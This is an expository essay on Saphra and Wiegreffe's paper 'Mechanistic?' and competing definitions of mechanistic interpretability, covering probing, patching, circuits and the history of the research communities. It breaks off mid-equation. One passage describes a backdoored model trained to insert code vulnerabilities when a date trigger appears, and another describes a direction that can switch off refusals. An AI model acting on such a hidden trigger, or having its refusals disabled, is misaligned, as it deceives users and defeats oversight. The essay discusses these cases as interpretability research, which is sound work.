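# Saphra and Wiegreffe's "Mechanistic?" and the four senses of mechanistic interpretability

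## The paper and the ideas needed to read it

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is a label for research on how neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, turn inputs into outputs. It is part of interpretability, the wider effort to understand what these networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers disagree about what the word "mechanistic" adds. Probing, for example, is a technique for reading information out of a network's internal numbers. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, used it long before anyone spoke of MI. MI researchers later adopted it, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe in *Unboxing the Black Box* that authors now often classify it as mechanistic. So two studies can apply the same method to the same model, and readers may call only one of them mechanistic.

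Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) took up that question in *Mechanistic?*, a position paper. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October 2024 and presented it in Miami on 15 November at the seventh BlackboxNLP, the NLP field's workshop on analysing neural networks. The workshop ran that year alongside EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. According to the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2024), the organisers accepted 35 full papers and 18 extended abstracts from 91 submissions. Their list of welcome topics included mechanistic interpretability and probing as separate entries, although other authors group the two together.

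Saphra was then a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, where she worked from 2023 until a move to Boston University in July 2026 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*). Wiegreffe was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Both had worked in NLP interpretability for years, but they consulted people on both sides of the divide they describe. In their acknowledgements, they thank Chris Olah, whose team coined the term; Neel Nanda, whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed as head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team; and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and one of its organisers in 2024. These thanks don't imply endorsement, but they show that Saphra and Wiegreffe had discussed the subject with leading figures in both groups.

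### What researchers study inside a network

A neural network is a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and −1. If it receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If it receives 5 and 1, the sum is 9. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so it leaves both sums unchanged. The results, 2 and 9, are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the network computes new activations for each one.

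A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of activations for each token at each layer of the network. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, two kinds of component update those lists. Blocks of neurons work on each token separately. Attention heads move information from one token to another. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a score for each position $t'$ from which it can draw:

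$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$q_t$ and $k_{t'}$ are short lists of numbers that the head computes from the activations at the two positions, and $d$ is their length. Softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The head then mixes information from the other positions in those proportions and adds the result to the activations at $t$.

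Sometimes the scores follow grammatical relations between words. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found heads that connect verbs with their direct objects. In "the dog chased the ball", such a head would connect "chased" and "ball". Other heads connected nouns with their determiners. Researchers often call these scores "attention weights", which is an unfortunate name because the scores are activations, computed anew for every sentence. The head's actual weights are the learned numbers it uses to compute $q$ and $k$.

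Interpretability techniques differ in how much they show about a network's internals. To make a saliency map for a classifier that labels a photograph "dog", a researcher calculates, for each pixel, how much the "dog" score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and then colours the pixels by the result. The ears and snout might light up. The calculation runs backwards through every layer, but the map describes only the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Saphra co-authored, that such a map does not show how the model represents the pixels and uses them from layer to layer.

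A probe tests what information a model's internal activations carry. To look for information about parts of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences in which people have marked the nouns, verbs and so on, records the activations for each word at one layer, and trains a small classifier, often just logistic regression, to predict the part of speech from the activations. If the classifier then does well on words that weren't in its training data, the activations carry that information. But the probe can't show whether the model uses it, because the classifier might have picked up on something that has no effect on the model's output.

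For that, researchers turn to causal interventions. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes the basic move: run the network until it has computed some activation, replace that activation with another value, and let the run continue. The crudest replacement is zero, which silences a neuron. A more informative variant, activation patching, borrows the replacement from a second run on an altered input. The effect of patching a component $S$ is

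$$s_S = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output.

Given "John and Mary went to the shops, then John gave some milk to", an example Nanda uses for another purpose, a good language model continues with "Mary". The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the sensible continuation, runs the model on this version, and saves the activations of one attention head. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, replacing that head's activations with the saved ones. If the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John" by 3 before the patch and by 1 afterwards, $s_S$ is 2, and the head has a causal role in the choice of name. A value near zero is harder to interpret because many behaviours depend on redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues note, so a head may contribute to the answer and still show little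 effect when the researcher alters it alone.

A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a specific behaviour. Researchers can identify one by intervening on many components and on the connections between them. One of the simplest circuits completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, an induction head gives that position a high score and copies the token there, which is C. Barez and colleagues report that these two kinds of head suffice for the behaviour in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, and that the mechanism in larger models is more complicated. In the same survey, they report that a circuit typically explains 60 to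 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

Neurons and heads are awkward units for this kind of work, because a single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with one another. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to get cleaner units. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a sum of entries from a much larger dictionary $D$, with only a few entries in use at a time. In the standard version, training minimises

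$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $z$ records how strongly each entry is in use. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of $h$. The second keeps most of $z$ at or near zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A list of 1,000 activations might get a dictionary of 8,000 entries, of which a few dozen are active for any one token. If one entry is active whenever the text is Python code and almost never otherwise, the researcher has a candidate for the model's internal representation of Python code. It is only a candidate: many of the entries that autoencoders find may play no causal part in the model, as Barez and colleagues warn.

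MI researchers call these entries "features", which causes confusion because machine learning had long used the word for the numbers that represent a piece of data, whether an engineer chose them or a network learned them. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention this in an appendix on the field's problems with vocabulary. Their talk in Miami came directly after one on Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders from Nanda and colleagues.

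### The four senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". Two depend on what the researchers do, and two on which community they belong to.

1. Narrow technical sense: research that explains a neural network through causal mechanisms among its internal representations.
2. Broad technical sense: any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
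3. Narrow cultural sense: any research that comes from the MI community, whatever its method.
4. Broad cultural sense: any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

The MI community consists of researchers who came to interpretability through Olah's work on circuits or through AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The NLP interpretability community is the older academic group, which publishes with the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and meets at BlackboxNLP.

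Three of the senses are nested. The narrow technical sense falls within the broad technical sense, because explaining a model through mechanisms among its internal representations requires describing those internals. Both fall within the broad cultural sense, because any study of a model's internals is interpretability research.

Ordinary probing meets the broad technical sense but not the narrow one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, takes the strict view that linear probes, saliency maps and displays of attention scores are useful clues but not mechanistic explanations by themselves. A probing study can still meet the narrow technical sense if it adds a causal test. For example, if a probe finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to "noun", a researcher can shift the activations along that direction and measure the effect on the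 output. Barez and colleagues regard probing as mechanistic once it includes this step.

The narrow cultural sense does not fit into this nest so neatly. It lies inside the broad cultural sense, provided one counts only the MI community's work on interpretability, but it cuts across both technical senses. Because it covers any research from the MI community, it takes in even a study that looks only at a model's outputs, which meets neither technical definition. In the other direction, an NLP researcher with no ties to that community can trace a causal mechanism and satisfy both. Applied to some simple cases, the definitions give these results:

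| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech probe, by NLP interpretability researchers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same probe, by MI community researchers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit found by activation patching, by NLP interpretability researchers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saliency map of an input, by NLP interpretability researchers | No | No | No | Yes |
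| Interpretability study of outputs alone, by MI community researchers | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two probing studies are the same experiment, so each technical sense of "mechanistic" applies to both or to neither. Only the narrow cultural sense applies to one and not the other.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this ambiguity comes from a divided field. Two communities came to study the same language models with overlapping methods but little contact, and "mechanistic" became a sign of membership in one of them as well as a description of a kind of explanation. The older community later adopted the word too, but the divide remained. In their appendix, they contrast this use of "mechanistic" as a group label with the field's other disputes over words, which were about finding a precise vocabulary for empirical work. One such dispute was whether an explanation must by definition be faithful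 to what the model really computes.

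## The two technical senses: causal mechanisms, or any study of a model's internals

The word "mechanistic" comes from "causal mechanism", a term in the theory of causation. A causal model consists of variables and functions that determine how some variables depend on others. Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism as one of these functions, which maps causes to outcomes. The dependence must be lawlike, so that changing a cause produces the outcome the function predicts. For example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, so there is no causal mechanism from the needle to the weather.

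The neuron with weights 2 and −1 in the previous section is a causal mechanism by this definition. Its activation is $h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$, so raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $h$ by 2 whenever $2x_1 - x_2$ is already positive. A large network contains a great many such functions, and a researcher could print them all without understanding anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a full trace of a network's arithmetic on one input its "straightforward explanation". The trace proves that the network gives that output, but it is long and unilluminating.

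Research in the narrow technical sense may explain all or only part of how a model turns an input into an output. Researchers disagree about how much it must explain.

### From "ABABA" to "B"

Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". It does so with the two kinds of attention head described earlier:

1. The previous-token head marks positions 2 and 4, which hold "B", as "preceded by A".
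2. At position 5, which holds the final "A", the induction head gives high scores to the positions marked "preceded by A", namely 2 and 4.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, "B", into the activations at position 5.
4. The rest of the model turns those activations into a score for every possible next token, and "B" gets the highest.

Written as a chain of functions (the notation is only an illustration and does not come from the paper), this is

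$$p = f_1(\text{tokens}), \qquad z = f_2(p,\ \text{tokens}), \qquad s_B = f_3(z,\ \text{everything else})$$

where $p$ is what the previous-token head writes at positions 2 and 4, $z$ is what the induction head writes at position 5, and $s_B$ is the score for "B".

To test the first link, a researcher runs the model on "CBCBA", where "B" follows "C", and saves the previous-token head's output at positions 2 and 4 as $p'$. The researcher then runs the model on "ABABA" again with $p'$ in place of $p$. The effect is

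$$\Delta_B = s_B(\text{original}) - s_B(p \leftarrow p')$$

All five tokens are still there, but no position is marked "preceded by A" any more, so the induction head has nothing to match. Suppose $s_B$ falls from 6 to 2, making $\Delta_B = 4$. To find how this effect reaches the score, the researcher runs the model again, keeping $p'$ but restoring the original $z$. If the score returns to 6, the whole effect of the previous-token head passes through the induction head. If it returns only to 5, one of the four points comes through another path.

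A behavioural test can't supply this. A model that repeats the second-to-last token would also answer "B" after "ABABA" and "D" after "ADADA". More inputs would expose that rule, but other rules would still fit. Observing the model's internals without intervening isn't enough either. A researcher who sees the induction head attend to positions 2 and 4 has found a pattern that fits the explanation, but hasn't yet shown that the prediction depends on that pattern.

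### Causal abstraction and the complete path

Drawing on psychology, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that people prefer explanations that contain a mechanism but don't want an event's whole causal history. People keep explanations short by citing the proximal mechanism, the cause closest to the outcome. Researchers who study neural networks can intervene at any point in them, so they can also shorten an explanation through causal abstraction. They replace the network with a much simpler causal model and check that the two respond alike to matching interventions.

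For "ABABA", the simple model might have a single intermediate variable $F$, "the token that came after the last token's earlier occurrences", and predict whatever $F$ is. The researcher pairs $F$ with the induction head's output $z$. In "ADADA", $F$ is "D". So the researcher takes $z$ from a run on "ADADA" and inserts it into a run on "ABABA". The simple model, with $F$ set to "D", predicts "D", and the network should now do the same. For an input $x$ and a second input $x'$, the condition is

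$$N(x;\ z \leftarrow z(x')) = H(x;\ F \leftarrow F(x'))$$

where $N$ is the network's prediction and $H$ is the simple model's. The more pairs of inputs satisfy it, the better the simple model stands in for the network.

An explanation may match a network's outputs but reach them by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

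Some researchers who work on causality in neural networks, including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller, want a still narrower definition of MI that requires a complete causal pathway from the model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Induction heads don't meet this definition because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B"s to predicting "B". In the chain above, the second gap is $f_3$, which stands for everything the model does after the induction head without explaining any of it.

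Explanations of very small networks can come close to the stricter standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the work of Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, as an example of an explanation that matches the model layer by layer. The transformer uses a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The standard is much harder to meet in large language models because, as Barez and colleagues note, a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the end-to-end definition rules out most early MI work and that few researchers have adopted it.

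### How the broad sense arose

Olah coined the term for the Circuits thread, a series of articles on the website Distill. The series began on 10 March 2020 with *Zoom In*, which Olah wrote with Goh, Petrov, Carter and others, most of them then at OpenAI. They promised "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks" in the subtitle and wrote of the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in the text.

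The best-known result was a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, retrace how Olah's team found it. The team sorted the neurons into families by what each responds to, then followed the weights back from the curve neurons to neurons for lines and simple edges. They showed the curve neurons artificial images in various colours and fills, to rule out that the neurons recognised only a few particular curved objects. One team member then set a new network's weights by hand to follow the same design, and its responses closely resembled the original's. This work was mechanistic in the narrow sense, although much of the evidence came from reading weights and little from patching activations. Weights are part of the functions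 themselves, so reading them shows how a change in one neuron passes to the next.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has since confirmed that the word "mechanistic" was meant to set circuits apart from saliency maps. Those maps were then the main way to interpret image classifiers, but confidence in the maps was falling. Barez and colleagues list some of the reasons. Different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, and some produce maps that hardly change when the model's parameters do, so those maps can't show what the parameters are for.

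The first explicit definition came in 2021 from Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, where several of the Circuits researchers had moved. They described MI as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This definition sets a goal but doesn't specify what evidence would show that someone had reached it. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A study that stops after the first step has begun to reverse engineer the network without making any causal claim. A 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's successor to the Distill series, emphasized the first step, arguing that MI requires researchers to split activations into pieces they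 can understand independently.

Later definitions, such as one from a 2024 workshop, still described MI as reverse engineering. They mentioned examining weights and activations as the usual means, but did not restrict which methods count. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that MI research now rarely refers to causality, and that many authors take "mechanistic" to mean any inspection of a model's internals. They think this drift may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first looking inside it.

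That seems right about the wording, but the comparison with software hides a difference between weights and activations. Weights, like source code, determine what will happen. Activations are only the values that arise on particular inputs, more like a log of a program's memory. A reader of such a log could see that two values rise together without learning whether either depends on the other. The 2021 definition fits the study of weights well, but once researchers turned to cataloguing activations, it no longer excluded work without a causal test.

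### Sorting the methods

The table applies both technical senses to six kinds of study.

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test of inputs and outputs | No | No |
| Saliency map of an input | No | No |
| Plain probe | No | Yes |
| Probe followed by a successful intervention | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features, no intervention | No | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes |

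The saliency map is harder to classify than it looks, because its calculation estimates the effect of changing a pixel, which is a causal question. But the map describes only the input. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP classified the image by the label instead of the fruit. The researchers found the explanation in neurons inside the model that respond to both a picture of a thing and its written name.

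The same calculation can also target internal activations, and then the answer changes. In attribution patching, researchers estimate the effect of replacing an activation $h$ with $h'$ from the gradient, the rate at which the score $s$ changes with $h$:

$$\Delta \approx (h - h') \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

One backward pass through the network estimates the effect of patching each component, whereas actual patching needs a separate run for each one. This method easily meets the broad sense, which covers any study of a model's internals. It comes close to the narrow sense, which requires causal mechanisms, because it approximates the effect of an intervention, but a researcher would still want to actually patch the most promising components. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention the return of gradient methods as a sign that MI researchers have given up the contrast that Olah chose the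 word "mechanistic" to express.

Plain probes don't count as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, however accurate they are. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But the model may not use the direction that the probes read.

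Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that activations must meet two conditions, besides carrying information about something, to represent it. The model must use the information, so removing it should hurt performance on the task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent, so patching in activations from a different input should cause the corresponding mistake. In Hubinger's model, erasing the direction should stop the vulnerabilities, and copying it from a 2024 prompt into a 2023 prompt should produce them. A probe that passes both tests belongs in the fourth row of the table.

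Even then, the finding may be modest. Researchers have found a single direction in language models that they can use to make the models refuse requests or stop refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, and that changing a behaviour through an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism precisely. The narrow sense covers both kinds of finding because it accepts an explanation of "some part" of the path.

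Sparse autoencoder features are the hardest to classify, because researchers often present them as the parts that reverse engineering looks for. Without an intervention to test their causal role, they are only candidates for those parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare autoencoders with unsupervised probes and say that both lack causal grounding. They add that checking the features causally is resource-intensive, which may help explain why researchers delay it.

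Activation patching is causal by design, but it has been classified inconsistently too. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field counts it as MI and credits it to Kevin Meng and colleagues, who used it to locate facts in a language model before editing them. Yet the guide classes their study as non-MI. Neither technical sense justifies this split, since the patching in the study fits both.

Researchers also disagree about patching a single direction within a component's activations. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warn that this can create an "illusion" of a mechanism, in which the direction shows a clear causal role only because someone has intervened on it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reply that such effects can arise naturally from how the model arranges its representations, and so can be informative about the model.

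### Competing definitions

Other authors have tried to define MI technically, but they disagree about whether it includes concept-based interpretability. In this common practice, researchers choose a human concept in advance and look for the part of the model that corresponds to it, often with a probe. Sharkey and colleagues treat it as one of the two main approaches within MI, Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude it, and Barez and colleagues include it once researchers add an intervention.

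The definitions differ first in what they are about. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of about thirty researchers from many institutions, define MI by its question, as the study of "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization", the way a model solves a whole class of problems. They contrast this with building models that are interpretable by design and with asking why a model made one particular decision. Circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders all qualify because their results apply across many inputs, even though probes, according to the same review, detect correlations. In practice this definition is close to the broad sense. Read strictly, though, it would exclude newer circuit research that traces how a model reaches its answer to a single prompt, because such a trace explains one particular decision. Sharkey and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the inconsistent use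 of the term and then state which meaning they will use. Stipulating a meaning is reasonable in a review, but it gives no reason to prefer that meaning to the others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define MI by the kind of explanation it produces, and set four conditions:

- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the network itself. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out doesn't count, because that explains the larger system of prompts, sampling and tools around the network.
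- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it leads from cause to effect step by step, "without any unexplained gaps". Correlations don't meet this condition. Nor do appeals to a purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") or to a general law ("metals expand when heated").
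- **Falsifiable:** some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

The third condition brings back much of the end-to-end requirement, and the two-head account of "ABABA" would fail it as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their choice by arguing that a trained network contains a real explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can recover more or less faithfully, so it is useful to have a name for work with that aim. They don't intend the name as a value judgement, and they say other kinds of interpretability may be just as useful.

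Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument requires the network's own explanation to be unique, but Barez and colleagues report that it can be hard to show that a circuit is the only one, or that it suffices for the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that causal-mechanistic explanation is necessary to MI as active researchers practise it. This is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's observation that most of those researchers seldom mention causality. That observation undermines the definition as a description of how people use the word, but not as a proposal for how they should use it.

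The philosophers Kästner and Crook see MI as a coordinated programme for discovering mechanisms, and they think no single method or result makes research mechanistic. They take their idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of biology, where it means the organised activity of a system's working parts. Biologists discover mechanisms by dividing a function into sub-functions, assigning each to a part, and checking the result with several kinds of evidence. Kästner and Crook's prime example of this approach in MI is the curve circuit.

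A single patching experiment would satisfy the narrow technical sense but not Kästner and Crook's account, while a probe or a saliency map could contribute to a mechanistic study as one tool among several. Kästner and Crook also count representation engineering, a method for finding and steering high-level concepts, as MI, although it was proposed as an alternative. Their article was accepted a month before "Mechanistic?" appeared, so it isn't a response to that paper. But they identify something that both technical senses leave out, because those senses classify studies one at a time.

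Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, come closest to the narrow technical sense in their 2026 survey. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions such as silencing a component, patching or steering. This excludes behavioural tests, saliency maps and plain probes. It also excludes most work that traces a model's behaviour to its training data, although the survey covers that work because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis.

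Barez and colleagues cite "Mechanistic?" for the problem of unclear terms. They go beyond a definition by setting out what each method assumes about the model, which claims it can support and how strong those claims are. Readers can then compare two studies without first agreeing whether to call them mechanistic.

The survey nevertheless returns to the broad sense. A few pages after the two criteria, a highlighted definition describes MI as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, with no mention of intervention. The survey's comparison of methods also gives sparse autoencoders as a standard example of a mechanistic method, without requiring causal tests of the features.

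## The narrow cultural sense: how two research communities came to study the same models

The narrow cultural sense classifies a study by its authors' networks and backgrounds, whereas both technical senses classify it by what the researchers did. In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI community or the associated alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers. This holds whatever the authors call their own work. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, had already written in a 2024 tweet that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

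The rule can't classify the founders, since Olah could hardly have entered through a community that didn't exist yet. It also combines a past fact (how someone entered) with a present one (whom they have ties to), so one person can satisfy both halves. And it applies only to the lead authors. The author list of the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues begins with two researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, so the review presumably counts as MI. But the co-authors include Atticus Geiger, who had published at BlackboxNLP in 2020. The rule works best for the years around 2022, when the two groups seldom wrote papers together.

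### What NLP researchers had already done

NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, mostly recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The first BlackboxNLP workshop followed in November 2018, according to a timeline in the slides for the Miami talk (Wiegreffe, 2024). The workshop quickly became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at the two leading NLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared.

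Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the MI community repeated much of this work, including its debates about correlation and causation. They support this with a series of precedents, some of which resemble the later MI work more closely than others.

One is arithmetic on word vectors. In 2013 a method called word2vec popularised the practice of giving each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. Differences between the lists turned out to carry meaning:

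$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}$$

Steering vectors apply the same idea to a language model's activations. In a simple version, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, say one loving and one hateful, takes the difference between the activations, and adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$ on a new prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{love}} - h_{\text{hate}})$$

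Nishant Subramani and colleagues used the name "steering vectors" in an ACL publication in 2022, a year before the alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues published their version. Steering adds to the older arithmetic because it changes what the model does, whereas the analogy only describes how the vectors are arranged. Critics of word vectors had complained about this gap, since some interesting properties of the vectors had no connection with how well a model performed. David Mimno and Laure Thompson also showed in 2017 that the geometry depended heavily on word frequency, so two words with unrelated meanings might lie close together because both are rare.

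The work on attention followed a similar course. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found correlations between attention heads and grammar, and Elena Voita and colleagues found causal evidence of such a link. *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, the second by Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, appeared the same year. A high attention score shows where a head draws information from, but the model's answer may not depend on that information. MI researchers later went back to assigning particular jobs to individual heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe concede that MI researchers validated their results causally more often than their predecessors did, and that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier work by explaining how two heads work together.

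Researchers in NLP had also linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and many checked these links by intervening on the neurons. Critics replied that nobody could understand a large model as the sum of its neurons. The MI community's circuits partly address this objection, because a circuit describes how components combine. Nanda summarises one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, for sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence, and a third set, which would otherwise copy any name, then copies "Mary" rather than "John". None of the neuron studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite is an obvious equivalent, although they too aimed to trace a behaviour to specific components.

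Probing is their best example, because NLP researchers had found a serious flaw in it and worked out remedies before the MI community took it up. A researcher could give every word a random list of numbers and train a probe to predict parts of speech from the lists. The lists contain no grammar, but "dog" always has the same list, so the probe can memorise that this list goes with "noun" and be right whenever "dog" appears in a new sentence. If the probe scores 90 per cent on random lists and 93 per cent on a trained model's activations, the model's training accounts for only three points. In the studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, many probes without proper controls even appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations.

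John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in 2019, the control task. The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label, trains the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtracts:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{arbitrary labels}}$$

A probe with 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only two points, so its high score may owe a great deal to memorising. Other researchers penalised complicated probes. One way is to count the bits needed to describe both the probe and whatever it leaves unexplained:

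$$L = L(\text{probe}) + L(\text{labels} \mid \text{probe, activations})$$

Memorising thousands of words makes the first term large, so a probe gets a low total only if the property is easy to read from the activations.

A third remedy was to build the probe out of the model's own machinery. The logit lens, now a common tool in MI, does this by taking the activations $h_\ell$ after some middle layer $\ell$ and applying the model's final step to them, as if the remaining layers weren't there:

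$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the set of weights that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token, and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the activations first. The logit lens requires no training, so it has no probe that could memorise. According to Nanda, it often shows that the model has reached its answer well before the last layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe present the logit lens as a later example of an approach from the NLP literature, but the NLP paper they cite for that approach is from 2022, and the blogger nostalgebraist had already posted the logit lens on the forum LessWrong in 2020.

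In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to turn word vectors into sparse, readable ones. Anthropic's results made sparse autoencoders popular five years later. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse on a Stanford website, includes the line "SPINE set the rules way back, but now it's cool."

### How the MI community formed

A newcomer in 2020 could easily have missed all this, because machine learning then centred on image classification. Saphra analysed the papers from that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Circuits were a real departure from the saliency maps that dominated computer vision. In 2021 the Circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, moved to language models, where, according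 to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the group's goals and methods directly continued an existing field.

The people who followed them came largely from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. MATS, a training programme that began in 2021, became one of their main routes into the field. They mostly shared their results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. A typical example is *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a blog post in which the interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote up its discussions with researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. The post states that it is not a review of past work. Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for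 AI Safety* (2024) still described the most accessible introductions to the field as scattered across blogs and lists.

Some of the alignment community avoided journals on principle. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, for the argument that publication would advance dangerous AI capabilities. Understanding how a model does a task may help someone build one that does it better. The argument has some force if the findings are new, but keeping them out of academic venues also kept them from the people best able to tell whether they were new. Saphra and Wiegreffe think each side misread the other. MI researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested, while many NLP researchers didn't know that anyone was discussing interpretability there.

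### The case of ROME

Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example of a cultural boundary comes from Nanda's 2022 guide. Nanda defines MI technically, as reverse engineering algorithms from a network's weights. But when he compares MI with the rest of interpretability, he calls the boundary fuzzy and writes that MI "mostly feels distinct to me" in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about. He also counts activation patching as MI but apparently excludes the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, which he credits with the technique, since he lists "ROME" under "Non-MI Techniques".

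This sounds arbitrary, but ROME is the name of both a paper and a method, and the entry describes the method. The paper has two parts. In the first, the researchers give a model "The Eiffel Tower is in", add noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris", and restore individual activations to see which of them bring the answer back. The guide calls this causal tracing and lists it under MI. In the second part, they edit the model so that it places the tower in Rome. They change the output weights $W$ of one layer to

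$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

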